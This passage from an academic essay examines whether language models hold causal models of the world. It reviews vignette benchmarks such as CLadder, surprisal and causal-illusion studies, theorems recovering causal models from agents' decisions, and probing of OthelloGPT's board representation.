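Zhijing Jin and colleagues published CLadder, a much larger test of the same kind, in 2023. It contains about 10,000 yes/no questions across Pearl's three levels. Each question starts as an SCM with a graph and probabilities. A program pairs the SCM with one of ten types of query, such as explaining away or the average effect of a treatment, and the SCM determines the correct answer. The program then takes names for the variables from a story and uses a template to turn everything into English. Because the names are added after the answer is fixed, the same causal problem can appear with ordinary names, in an anti-commonsense version, or with nonsense words.

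In one question, some patients are assigned a drug treatment and others aren't. Among those assigned it, 59% take all their drugs and 29% have freckles. Among the others, 18% take all their drugs and 30% have freckles. Will taking all the assigned drugs increase the chance of freckles? Comparing people who take their drugs with people who don't could mislead us, because an unobserved factor may influence both drug-taking and freckles. But if assignment affects freckles only through drug-taking, we can estimate the effect by dividing the 1-point drop in freckles by the 41-point rise in drug-taking. This gives −1/41, or about −0.02, so the answer is "no". A model could also answer "no" just because drugs don't usually cause freckles.

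Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, tried to separate these two routes by replacing the variable names with placeholders. "Smoking" becomes X1, "cancer" becomes X2, and the probabilities and the causal wording stay the same. A model that reasons from the stated structure should do equally well on both versions. They call the familiar names "lexical anchors", and read any drop in accuracy as a sign that the model was relying on them. Five smaller models, with 3.8 to 14 billion weights, had these average scores on 500 questions per level:

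| Level of question | Accuracy with ordinary names (%) | Accuracy with placeholders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| Intervention | 61.8 | 54.2 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0 | 53.4 |

The drop of 7.6 points on intervention questions appeared in all five models. It was largest for questions about whether a treatment causes an outcome, which are closest in form to statements such as "smoking causes cancer". It also varied by topic. Scores fell by 21.3 points for stories about vaccines and 12.1 for stories about smoking, but rose by 8.8 for stories about water. Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little evidence of structural causal reasoning once the familiar names are removed.

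The lack of a drop in accuracy on association questions is weak evidence that placeholders don't simply make everything harder, though they take it as proof. The models scored about 51% on those questions to begin with, barely above guessing, so accuracy had little room to fall. The same applies to CLadder's nonsense-word questions, where adding placeholders made no difference.

The replacement also damaged some questions. In the freckles example, the placeholder version replaces "freckles" with X3, but its final question is about X2, which stands for "treatment". In another, "drink coffee" is unchanged, while "drinking coffee" becomes "X2 coffee". Yu and Zhou acknowledge some awkward grammar and argue that it can't be the main cause of the drop. That may be true, but the freckles question changed meaning, and they don't report how often this happened.

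The low scores on the nonsense-word questions are better evidence, because those questions were never garbled. One model answered "no" to every intervention question and another answered "yes" to 92% of them. The other three gave varied answers that were right about half the time. These models could not do the task without familiar words, at least when they had to answer immediately with a single "yes" or "no".

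Nine larger open-weight models, some from 2025 and 2026, lost almost as much on intervention questions with placeholders, 6.7 points on average. On two other benchmarks, CRASS and e-CARE, they lost 29.6 and about 18 points, but those two figures are hard to interpret. CRASS and e-CARE test commonsense knowledge of causes and don't come with an SCM, so Yu and Zhou replaced every noun. This removed much of the information needed to answer the questions, which CLadder supplies in the question itself. For example, nobody can say what would have happened had someone touched a fire once "fire" has become X2.

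The study doesn't include closed models such as GPT or Gemini. In *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*, Babu Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025) tested a range of recent models on CLadder's commonsense, anti-commonsense and nonsense questions. Larger models generally handled the changes better, but every model still had difficulties, especially with counterfactuals. These results and Gemini 2.5 Pro's steady answers to collider vignettes with random names suggest that reliance on familiar words differs a lot between models and tasks. A researcher who wants to rule out this reliance has to test the particular model.

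### A missing cause

Stories leave out most of what happens, and a reader with a causal model of baking can use everyday knowledge to fill in the missing steps. Relying on such knowledge therefore isn't always a shortcut. *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* (Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models also fill in missing steps. It used 21 stories about everyday activities that follow a script, or familiar sequence of events. In one, a woman bakes a cake and later adds star-shaped sprinkles. Earlier, the story either mentions that she got cake decorations, states that there were none, or doesn't mention them.

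The researchers timed 251 people as they each read three stories. People read the sentence about the sprinkles about 23% more slowly when the story had ruled out decorations than when it had mentioned them. When the story neither mentioned decorations nor ruled them out, people read the sentence as quickly as when it mentioned them, presumably because they assumed she had some.

For language models, the researchers measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each word in its context. This method doesn't require a question, so a question's wording can't affect the result. The largest effect was for text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, whose surprisal at the sprinkles was about 80% higher when the story had ruled out decorations than when it had mentioned them. Most of the smaller models showed no reliable difference. But none of the models treated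 a missing cause as people did. For text-davinci-003, the sprinkles were about as surprising when the story left out decorations as when it ruled them out.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the models don't use script knowledge effectively. But they note that a story that rules out cake decorations still contains the words "cake decorations", which make sprinkles more likely as a topic. The contradiction may raise surprisal while the related words lower it, so the two effects may cancel out. In a smaller GPT-3 model, surprisal was higher when the story omitted the cause than when it denied it, which suggests that the related words had a strong effect. Word association can't explain everything, though, because then denying the cause would have lowered surprisal as much as stating it, and at least in the larger models, the word "no" made a difference several sentences later.

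It's also unclear how much the comparison with reading times can show. People may read a sentence quickly because it makes sense, even if they would not have predicted it. Surprisal depends on what else could have come next in the story. A model could represent sprinkles as plausible and still give them a low probability because it gave icing a much higher one.

### Medicines that make no difference

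Other tests give the model data instead of a causal structure. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, adapted a task that psychologists use to study the illusion of causality. The participant reads a list of patients that shows whether each one took a medicine and whether each one recovered. The recovery rate is the same with and without the medicine, for example 40 out of 100 in each group. The participant then rates the medicine's effectiveness from 0 to 100. By the usual standard, the correct rating is 0.

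Carro and colleagues wrote 1,000 such lists, with 20 to 100 patients each, and gave every list to three models ten times. The average rating was 76 for GPT-4o-Mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o-Mini never answered 0, while Claude did in 4.6% of cases and Gemini in 20.5%.

Some lists were about real drugs such as paracetamol, and others about invented ones such as "Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn disorder". If the models had relied on knowledge of particular drugs, they should have rated the invented ones lower, but they rated them slightly higher. The models could still have relied on a general expectation that medicines work, because people usually write about medicines that do, and the prompt describes Glimber as a medicine that can potentially resolve the crisis immediately.

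Carro and colleagues' data don't show that language models reproduce causal language without understanding it, although they take their results as support for that view. Every list had an equal recovery rate in both groups, so we don't know whether the models would have given higher ratings to medicines that worked. If they would have, they were sensitive to the evidence but started from too high a baseline. The models also had to reply with a number without writing out any reasoning, and they may simply avoid the ends of a scale. The study had no human comparison group. People often make this error too, and psychologists don't conclude from it that people lack causal models.

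### Failing with the ability to succeed

Linguists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. Someone who can multiply may still make a mistake when tired. A wrong answer to a vignette is therefore weaker evidence against an inner causal model than it appears.

Yu and Zhou tried CausalCoT, a prompt that CLadder introduced for GPT-4. It instructs the model to identify the causal graph, work out the type of question, decide which variables to adjust for and then calculate. The five smaller models often failed to end with a usable "yes" or "no", in 15% to 70% of cases depending on the model. Their average accuracy with ordinary names was 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. That shortfall is better explained by the unusable answers than by poor causal understanding.

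A different prompt had the opposite effect on one of these models, Qwen2.5-14B. When given five solved questions with ordinary names, it got 72% of the placeholder questions right, compared with 64% of the original questions without examples. It could therefore do more than its first score suggested, but it is less clear what it learned from the examples. Some CLadder questions, such as the one about coffee, can be answered correctly by checking which of two percentages is larger, and a model might learn that rule from a few examples without understanding what an intervention is.

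The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways researchers can be biased towards the human case. One is to treat a language model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability, overlooking other obstacles such as the format of the task. The other is to dismiss the method behind a model's success because people do the task differently. Hong and colleagues come close to the first bias when they justify giving their models no examples, arguing that language models should be able to use script knowledge without examples because people do. But people in an experiment know that they are reading a story and are supposed to follow it, whereas a model that predicts text has no such instructions unless someone provides them.

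This defence of language models has limits, because if any failure can be blamed on performance, no result could count against competence. To use the defence fairly, a researcher has to name the obstacle, remove it and show that the model then succeeds. The difficulty is doing this without giving away the answer. GPT-3 answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. When Zečević and colleagues prompted it with the same claim, described as "what most people say, but in reality", it correctly continued that they weigh the same. The new wording added no facts about weight, so GPT-3 must already have had the information. But the wording also strongly hinted that the obvious answer was wrong.

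Psychologists treat this as a problem of construct validity, which Lin defines as accumulated evidence for a particular interpretation of a score. A construct is what a test is supposed to measure, such as anxiety or, here, an inner causal model. Because validity applies to the interpretation rather than the test, a vignette that measures causal reasoning in students may measure something else in a language model. Lin describes Oh and Demberg's finding that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of GPT models' moral preferences. If an explaining-away score changed as easily, it would be a poor measure of an inner causal model.

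Stable scores aren't enough either. Lin draws on a causal account of validity, by which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and changes in it produce changes in the score. For vignettes, this means that the network must contain a causal model of the story, and that altering this model must alter the answer. New items, invented names and minimal pairs change the story instead. They can make rival explanations less plausible, and a language model's success on all of them supports a strong as-if claim. But Lin's condition concerns what happens between the story and the answer, so the use claim also requires evidence about that process.

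### Reasoning on the page

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which improves their scores but may not supply the missing evidence of an inner causal model. GPT-3's score on the chain questions rose from 45% to 100% when the prompt included solved examples that spelled out each step. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing, lost only 3.2 points when Yu and Zhou replaced the names in CLadder's intervention questions, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. Babu Shrestha and colleagues got significantly better results on CLadder with two new prompting methods, which they describe as combining language models with formal reasoning.

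Zečević and colleagues point out that once a prompt contains a sample chain of thought, nobody can tell whether a model understands the task or copies the pattern. They would accept only success without examples as evidence of understanding. That seems too strict, since people also learn methods from worked examples, but the examples in GPT-3's prompt do make its perfect score hard to interpret.

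Even without examples, a language model that writes "Reb → fever ← Mar" can rely on the written graph for the rest of its answer. The model and its text together may then use a causal model, even though the network never holds all of it in its activations at once. This is just as good for someone who only wants correct answers, but it is weaker evidence for the use claim.

A model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what drove its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influence later ones. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solve 15 school maths problems in writing. Then they deleted one sentence at a time, kept the rest and had the model regenerate the next sentence with randomness switched off. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the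 original, the deleted sentence had influenced the original.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 multiple-choice questions about the results. Each question showed a model's reasoning up to a certain sentence and asked which one of four earlier sentences had influenced that sentence. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. They did better with DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than with Qwen-3 (21%). Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was right only 40% of the time.

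In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." When the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" was deleted, the model started to plan its approach instead. Deleting an earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, changed nothing, even though that sentence seems the more natural source.

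This example also shows a weakness in the method. The 60 metres are in the problem itself, so the model could still find them there after the researchers deleted the restatement. It may have used the restatement when it was available and the original when it wasn't. As with the poisoned coffee, removing a real cause can make no difference when there is a backup. A sentence can also change what the model writes next without changing its final answer. So the study gives good evidence that readers can't see how one step leads to another, but not that the written steps have no role in the solution.

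The problems were arithmetic, so the percentages may differ for causal vignettes, but the technique could be adapted to them. If a model writes down a graph for the Ling fever story, a researcher could reverse the graph's arrows, leave the story unchanged and let the model continue. If the model computes its answer from the written graph, a Reb bite should no longer lower its estimate for the Mar bite. If the estimate still falls, the answer came from something else, perhaps the original story or a structure the model never wrote down.

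## Mathematical results on what behaviour can reveal

Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that if a system chose well under every possible intervention on its environment, its choices would contain enough information to reconstruct the environment's causal model. They conclude that any system with this ability must have learned that model. Vignette experiments ask only a few questions about each story, and language models get many of them wrong. The implications for language models depend on what "learned" means here and on how close a vignette study can come to testing every intervention.

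### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about agents, which are systems that make decisions to achieve something. The agent makes a single decision, perhaps after observing some of the variables in its environment. It then receives a score, called its utility, which depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its decision from what it observes.

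In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, the agent is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and then moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the new patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

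The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agent makes the best possible decision after every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables, for example by fixing its value or by swapping "on" and "off". A mixture carries out one of several local interventions at random, with given probabilities.
- The researcher knows the utility function.
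- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. Predicting rain meets this condition, but steering a boat doesn't.
- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves, so the agent can't succeed by always following the same one.
- The variables in the model include all their common causes, although the agent need not observe them all.

In "almost all" environments, the agent's policies then determine the causal graph, and all its probabilities, for every variable that influences the utility directly or indirectly. The exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but never its average, and so never changes the best decision.

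### Reconstructing a model from guesses

Suppose a lamp has a faulty switch. X = 1 means the switch is on, and Y = 1 means the lamp is lit. An agent that can see neither the switch nor the lamp guesses whether the lamp is lit, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The researcher tells the agent that someone will turn the switch on with probability q, and will otherwise connect the lamp to a battery, which always lights it. This intervention is a mixture of do(X = 1), with probability q, and do(Y = 1), with probability 1 − q.

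When q is small, the battery probably lit the lamp, so the agent should guess "lit". When q is close to 1, the best guess depends on how well the switch works. Let p stand for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), the probability that the lamp is lit after someone turns the switch on. Under the mixture, the lamp is lit with probability qp + (1 − q). The agent should change its guess where this equals one half, which gives

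p = 1 − 1/(2q).

If the agent guesses "lit" below q = 5/7 and "unlit" above it, then p = 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. The researcher has measured the effect of an intervention without seeing the lamp or asking the agent for a probability. (If p were above one half, the agent would guess "lit" at every q, and the researcher would need a mixture in which the alternative is to put the lamp out.)

The researcher can then replace "turn the switch on" with other actions and find the new values of q at which the guess changes:

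| With probability q | Otherwise | Guess changes at q = | Probability that the lamp is lit after the action in the first column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the switch on | Connect the battery | 5/7 | 0.3 |
| Turn the switch off | Connect the battery | 5/9 | 0.1 |
| Leave everything alone | Connect the battery | 5/8 | 0.2 |

Turning the switch on instead of off raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3, so the graph has an arrow from the switch to the lamp. When nobody interferes, the probability is 0.2, halfway between the two, so the switch must be on half the time. That completes the causal model, although the agent has only guessed "lit" or "unlit" and never mentioned the switch.

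Richens and Everitt's general proof is similar. It starts with the variables that directly affect the utility, derives how each one responds to interventions on the others, and then moves back to their causes.

Records of how often the switch and the lamp are on together would not have shown which one causes the other. Richens and Everitt's result is a counterpart to the theorem about the limits of observational data. It shows that the best decisions under interventions determine the answer to every question about interventions, including questions about variables that the agent never observes. The result does not extend to counterfactuals, because it recovers a causal Bayes net, which lacks the noise terms that counterfactuals depend on.

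### Agents that make mistakes

No real system makes perfect decisions. Regret is the amount by which an agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible. In the lamp example, a regret of 0.05 means the agent's guess is right 5 percentage points less often than the best guess. Richens and Everitt's second theorem shows that if regret stays below a small limit for every mixture, the agent's policy still determines an approximate causal model. For small regrets, the largest possible error in the causal model's probabilities grows in proportion to the limit.

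If the limit is 0.05, the agent may change its guess anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, because the two guesses are almost equally good there. The researcher's estimate of p could then fall anywhere from 0.26 to 0.33, although the true value is 0.3. With a limit of 0.10, the estimate could fall anywhere from 0.22 to 0.36.

With a limit of 0.15, the estimate could be as low as 0.18 with the switch on and as high as 0.22 with the switch off, so the researcher might get the same number for both and miss the arrow. Richens and Everitt note that weak causal relations can disappear from the recovered graph in this way.

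The paper also proves the converse, that anyone with an approximate causal model can use it to find policies with low regret for any utility that depends on the model's variables. It therefore calls the policy and the causal model "informationally equivalent", meaning that anyone who has one can work out the other.

### Agents that pursue goals in several steps

The lamp agent's guess doesn't affect the lamp, but most agents change their surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem for such agents. Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities. The agent sees the current state and receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several sequences. If the agent achieves all such goals almost as often as possible, its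 policy approximately determines the environment's probabilities.

The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent's choice changes. Suppose that pushing a stuck door opens it with probability 0.3. The agent achieves its goal if it presses a red button and the door then opens at most k times in 20 pushes, or if it presses a blue button and the door then opens more than k times.

The button the agent presses shows which outcome it is aiming for. The door opens more than 5 times with probability 0.58, and more than 6 times with probability 0.39. A perfect agent therefore presses blue when k is 5 and switches to red when k is 6. Dividing that 6 by 20 gives 0.3, the probability that a push opens the door.

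Richens and colleagues prove that the error in a transition probability p is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10 when the agent can handle 50 subgoals, and 0.05 when it can handle 200. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model in this sense if it can handle long enough sequences.

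A simplified version of the method was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which suggests that an agent's good average performance can be enough for the method to work, at least in small environments.

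However, they prove that when an agent only tries to bring about the next state, its policy reveals nothing useful about the values of the transition probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

The transition probabilities also leave out some of the causal structure. If X and Y change at the same time, an arrow from X to Y can produce the same transitions as an arrow from Y to X. An agent can then pursue new goals in a familiar environment without knowing which way the arrow points, but it needs to know this to cope with interventions on X or Y. The 2024 theorem is therefore more relevant to whether a language model correctly represents the directions of the arrows in a collider.

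*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the 2025 theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as language models often do. The result requires the agent to achieve more than half the best possible success rate on each goal. Otherwise the agent could choose between the red and blue buttons by coin toss every time, and its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

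Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. For example, if a door opens with probability 0.3 on each push, a perfect agent would prefer the goal of having it stay shut for three pushes in a row (probability 0.34) to the goal of having it open on the next push. But it would prefer the opening to four failures in a row (0.24). From these two choices alone, an observer could infer that the door's probability of opening is between 0.28 and 0.32.

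The extension to agents that can't fully observe their environment is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent can act at random until it has pushed the door often enough, so it only needs to choose the right button at the start. Cifuentes points out that the agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states of the environment. If they referred to what the agent observes, a perfect agent would not always need to know the transition probabilities.

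### Preferences between interventions

These theorems all start from an agent's success in the real environment. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) starts instead from a person's preferences between interventions, and doesn't assume the person is right about anything. The interventions can be conditional, such as "if the interest rate is 5%, borrow a million dollars".

A person's causal beliefs show in which actions they are indifferent between. Suppose someone wants the lamp to be lit and thinks that turning on the switch is exactly as good as turning on the switch and connecting the battery. They evidently expect the switch to be enough. Someone who thought the switch was broken would want the battery connected as well.

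Halpern and Piermont list five axioms for such preferences. One is that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else, and another is that causal influence never runs in a circle. They prove that a person's preferences satisfy all five if and only if there is a causal model, a probability distribution over background conditions and a utility function such that the person always prefers the intervention with the higher expected utility.

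If someone's preferences violate Halpern and Piermont's axioms, no causal model of this kind fits those preferences. The result also covers beliefs that are consistent but false, such as the belief that Ling fever attracts mosquitoes. Richens and Everitt's method would treat the resulting bad decisions as regret, whereas Halpern and Piermont's would recover the false model. A researcher could ask a language model to choose between interventions and use the axioms to check whether its choices fit any causal model, even an incorrect one.

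The recovered model isn't always unique. Someone who doesn't care about the lamp is also indifferent to adding the battery, so their preferences don't reveal what they believe about the switch. Halpern and Piermont prove that the model is unique exactly when the preferences satisfy a stronger axiom.

Richens and colleagues point out that theorems of this type don't show that an agent has learned anything about its real environment. A causal model and a utility function might fit even an agent that acts completely at random, for instance if the utility function assigns every outcome the same value.

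### Two medical models that fit the same records

Researchers often see a system's decisions only under ordinary conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how well such observations predict what the system will do after an intervention. The paper assumes that a causal model guides the system's decisions and that this model is right about the effects of each decision in the environment where the system learned.

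In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome.

 

Suppose that the patients fall into five equally common types, which differ in background factors such as fitness. Types 1 and 4 naturally have good blood pressure. The system's task is to maximize the number of patients with a good outcome, here called recovery. Some patients then start to take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at the good level. The table shows which treatments lead to recovery, according to two causal models that the system might have:

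| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Recovers under ordinary conditions (both models) | Recovers with blood pressure fixed, Model 1 | Recovers with blood pressure fixed, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | Poor | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | Poor | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | Good | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B only | A only |
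| **Recovery rate** | | **A 40%, B 60%** | **A 20%, B 80%** | **A 80%, B 40%** |

Under ordinary conditions, the two models give the same results for every patient, and treatment B is better in both. When the second drug holds blood pressure constant, B is still better in Model 1, but A is better in Model 2. Someone who has only watched the system treat patients under ordinary conditions therefore can't tell which treatment it will choose when the second drug is given.

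The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen how these patients respond when their blood pressure is good. Types 1 and 4 together give B an advantage of one patient in five, or 0.2. The other three types might all recover only with B or all recover only with A. B's true advantage could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, the same limits that Bellot and colleagues' formulas give.

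Ordinary behaviour reveals more when the value the intervention sets is already common. If 90% of patients naturally had good blood pressure, the remaining 10% could change B's advantage by at most 0.1 in either direction. Observations alone would then often rule out one of the treatments.

This doesn't conflict with the 2024 theorem, which assumes that the researcher also sees the agent's decisions after interventions. A single decision about a patient on the second drug would show which treatment the system favours and rule out one of these two models. Like the medical records, the eleven collider questions cover only observations, not interventions.

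### A look-up table with the same policy

Even a complete set of decisions can't show how a system arrives at them. Suppose a table lists every value of q in steps of 0.01, with "lit" next to each value up to 0.71 and "unlit" next to the rest. Someone who applies Richens and Everitt's method to this table will find that turning on the switch lights the lamp about 30% of the time. A network that makes the same decisions by simulating the switch and the lamp would yield the same causal model, because the method uses only the decisions.

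The philosopher Ned Block argued in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place within a fixed time. A machine searches their list for a conversation that starts like the current one, and replies with the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but the only intelligence involved would be that of the programmers.

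Richens and Everitt's theorem holds however the agent was trained and whatever its architecture, so it can't distinguish between architectures. Richens and colleagues write that the world model is "encoded in the agent's policy", which means that someone could calculate it from the agent's choices, whereas the encoding claim is about the network's activations. They also state that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model, for example to plan. Similarly, Bellot and colleagues say that their causal models represent a system's decision-making, but not necessarily its actual cognitive architecture. A causal model recovered from a policy therefore supports only an as-if claim.

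The usual reply is that no real system could be such a lookup table. Suppose an environment has ten variables, each either on or off. An intervention can leave each variable alone, turn it on, turn it off or flip its value, which makes about a million combinations. Mixing two combinations at a time, with weights in steps of 1%, gives more than 50 trillion cases. If each variable has at most two direct causes, a causal model covers all of these cases with a graph and at most 40 probabilities. A network that has seen only a tiny fraction of the cases but gets new ones right can't be looking up stored answers, so it must have learned something more compact.

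Block could accept this reply, since he needed his machine to be possible only in principle. For explaining a particular network, it is a good reason to reject the table but a weaker reason to accept an inner causal model, because other compact procedures exist. For example, an agent could handle the first lamp mixture with the rule "guess 'lit' if q is below 5/7", which has no parts that stand for the switch or the lamp. The mutation sampler is another compact procedure, and it can closely imitate an exact collider.

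The reply also depends on the size of the problem. A network with billions of weights could easily store the twenty-five answers about the Mar bite. The case against a table is stronger if a language model gives correct answers about many unfamiliar graphs with many variables, especially if the questions combine interventions in ways unlikely to appear in its training text.

### How far vignette studies meet the assumptions

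Vignette studies clearly meet one of the theorem's conditions, because a model's answer has no effect on whether the visitor in the story was bitten. The other conditions are harder to meet.

The best answer has to change when the environment changes. Binz and Schulz's wine cask questions meet this condition better than questions that a model can mostly get right by always answering "yes".

The theorem's conditions and the vignette studies differ most in the number of interventions. The theorem assumes decisions after every mixture of local interventions on every variable, while the collider studies include no interventions and Binz and Schulz asked about only one. Richens and Everitt expect that a smaller set of interventions would still reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much.

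The gap would be easy to close for a small story. The proof identifies a variable's direct causes by fixing all the other variables and checking which of them make a difference. With three variables, this takes twelve questions, because for each variable the other two can be fixed in four ways. In the Ling fever story with two types of mosquito, the probability of fever should be 0 with neither bite, 0.8 with either bite alone and 0.96 with both. The probability of each bite should stay at 0.5 however the other two variables are set. These answers would distinguish the collider from the version with reversed arrows, provided that nothing outside the story influences more than one of the variables.

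A researcher can also ask a language model for a probability directly, so the mixtures aren't strictly necessary. They would still be a useful check, because a model that answers "30%" may make guesses that don't fit that number.

The theorem also requires answers close to the best possible. Many vignettes give no probabilities, so they have no definite best answer against which to measure regret. CLadder supplies probabilities, but the small models that Yu and Zhou tested with placeholders scored far too close to chance for the theorem to apply.

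Richens and colleagues note that an agent may have learned a world model but still do badly because it makes planning mistakes. In that case, probing its activations might reveal a world model that their method misses.

Researchers must also know the system's goal. Suppose the lamp agent loses one and a half times as much for wrongly guessing "lit" as for wrongly guessing "unlit". It should guess "lit" only if the probability that the lamp is lit is above 0.6, so it will change its guess at q = 4/7 instead of 5/7. A researcher who assumes that both losses are equal will calculate p as 0.125 instead of 0.3.

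A similar mistake is possible with language models, which learn to predict text and are usually trained further to give answers that people like. If a model answers as a typical person would, it may explain away too weakly because people do. A researcher who assumes that its answers are estimates of the correct probability would then infer the wrong causal model.

Finally, many vignettes state the causal structure in the prompt. The theorem concerns an agent that copes with interventions on an environment without being given its causal graph, so the information about the graph must come from the agent. If the prompt states that Reb and Mar bites each cause Ling fever, a researcher who recovers a collider from the answers may only be getting back what the prompt contained. The answers still show that the language model can turn a description into correct predictions, but not that it had learned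 the structure beforehand.

To test for that, a researcher would have to leave the structure out and ask about something the model could have learned about in training, such as the gas grill. Good answers about many interventions on the flame, the gas and the igniter would be evidence that the network's weights contain information about how a grill works. They would not show whether the network stores it as a causal graph, as a set of separate facts, or in some other form.

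## Small networks trained on data whose structure is known

It is easier to find out whether a network stores a causal graph, a set of separate facts or something else when researchers know the structure of its training data. They can write a small program that generates data and train a network on nothing else. They then know every variable and every causal arrow, whereas nobody can write down the causal model behind the text that a large language model trains on. This lets them compare the network's answers with the correct ones, including answers to questions they left out of its training. They can also train probes to predict, from the network's activations, the true values of variables that the network never saw. And when they edit those activations, they can calculate how the network's output should change if it uses the structure they think it does.

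The networks in these experiments are transformers, like today's language models, and they also learn by predicting the next token. A token is the unit in which a network reads and writes a sequence, and here it may be a move in a game, a letter or a number. How far findings about such narrow networks apply to large language models is a separate question.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white tiles on an 8 × 8 board. Each new tile must trap at least one of the opponent's tiles in a line between itself and another tile of its own colour, and the trapped tiles then change colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games that a program had generated by picking legal moves without any strategy. Each game was written as a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5". The network received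 no information about the board, the colours or the rules, but after training it almost always predicted legal moves.

The legal moves depend on the colour of the tile on each square, which the list of moves doesn't state. Li and colleagues looked for the colours in the activations with 64 probes, one for each square, which classified the square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, did badly. Probes that were small neural networks got about 98% of squares right at layer 7. Melanie Mitchell, who describes these experiments in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, was not impressed at first, because a powerful enough probe could learn to work out the board by itself even if the activations held only a compressed list of the moves.

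In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player who had just moved. With these labels, linear probes at layer 7 classified 99.5% of squares correctly. The earlier linear probes had apparently failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable, not because the network lacked the information. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the new result and couldn't.

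Both teams also edited the activations. For example, a game starts with white tiles on E4 and D5 and black tiles on D4 and E5. Black plays E3, which turns E4 black, and White can then play D3, F3 or F5. If researchers then edit the activations to encode a white tile on D4, without changing the list of moves played, D3 is illegal on the altered board, F3 and F5 remain legal, and F2, F4 and F6 become legal. A network that uses its encoded board should change its predictions in the same way. Mitchell reports that edits of this kind did change the predicted moves consistently, which is good evidence that the network encodes the board and uses it.

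A causal model has to cover how a move changes the board, as well as the board's current state. A list of tile colours doesn't include the rule that trapped tiles flip, just as a list of who has been bitten doesn't include the fact that bites cause fever. The network's activations hold the right board after each new move, so it must update the board somehow, but it could do this in several ways.

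In 2024, a group of student researchers looked for the method OthelloGPT uses to work out the board, and published their results in a blog post, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*. They found many separate rules that each apply to a small part of the board. One neuron's activation represents the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 become "yours". Another represents the rule that if B4 doesn't come before A4 in the list of moves, then B4 is empty. Some rules are sometimes wrong, and some contradict each other, but together they nearly always produce the right board. The students conjecture that the network has no short, clear procedure for updating the board. Mitchell, who knew of no peer review of the post, compares such a collection of rules to Ptolemy's epicycles and doubts that it would work on a 10 × 10 board.

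The network could still have a causal model even if it uses many local rules, because an SCM also consists of separate functions, one for each variable. The rules' inputs matter more. In Othello, the next board depends on the current board and the new move, but the rule about B4 uses the list of moves instead. If someone intervened by placing a tile on B4 without making a move, this rule would still classify the square as empty, whereas a causal model should classify it correctly.

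### What the probe contributes

Mitchell's worry about powerful probes applies to any probing study. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) developed a way to separate what the network has learned from what the probe learns during its own training.

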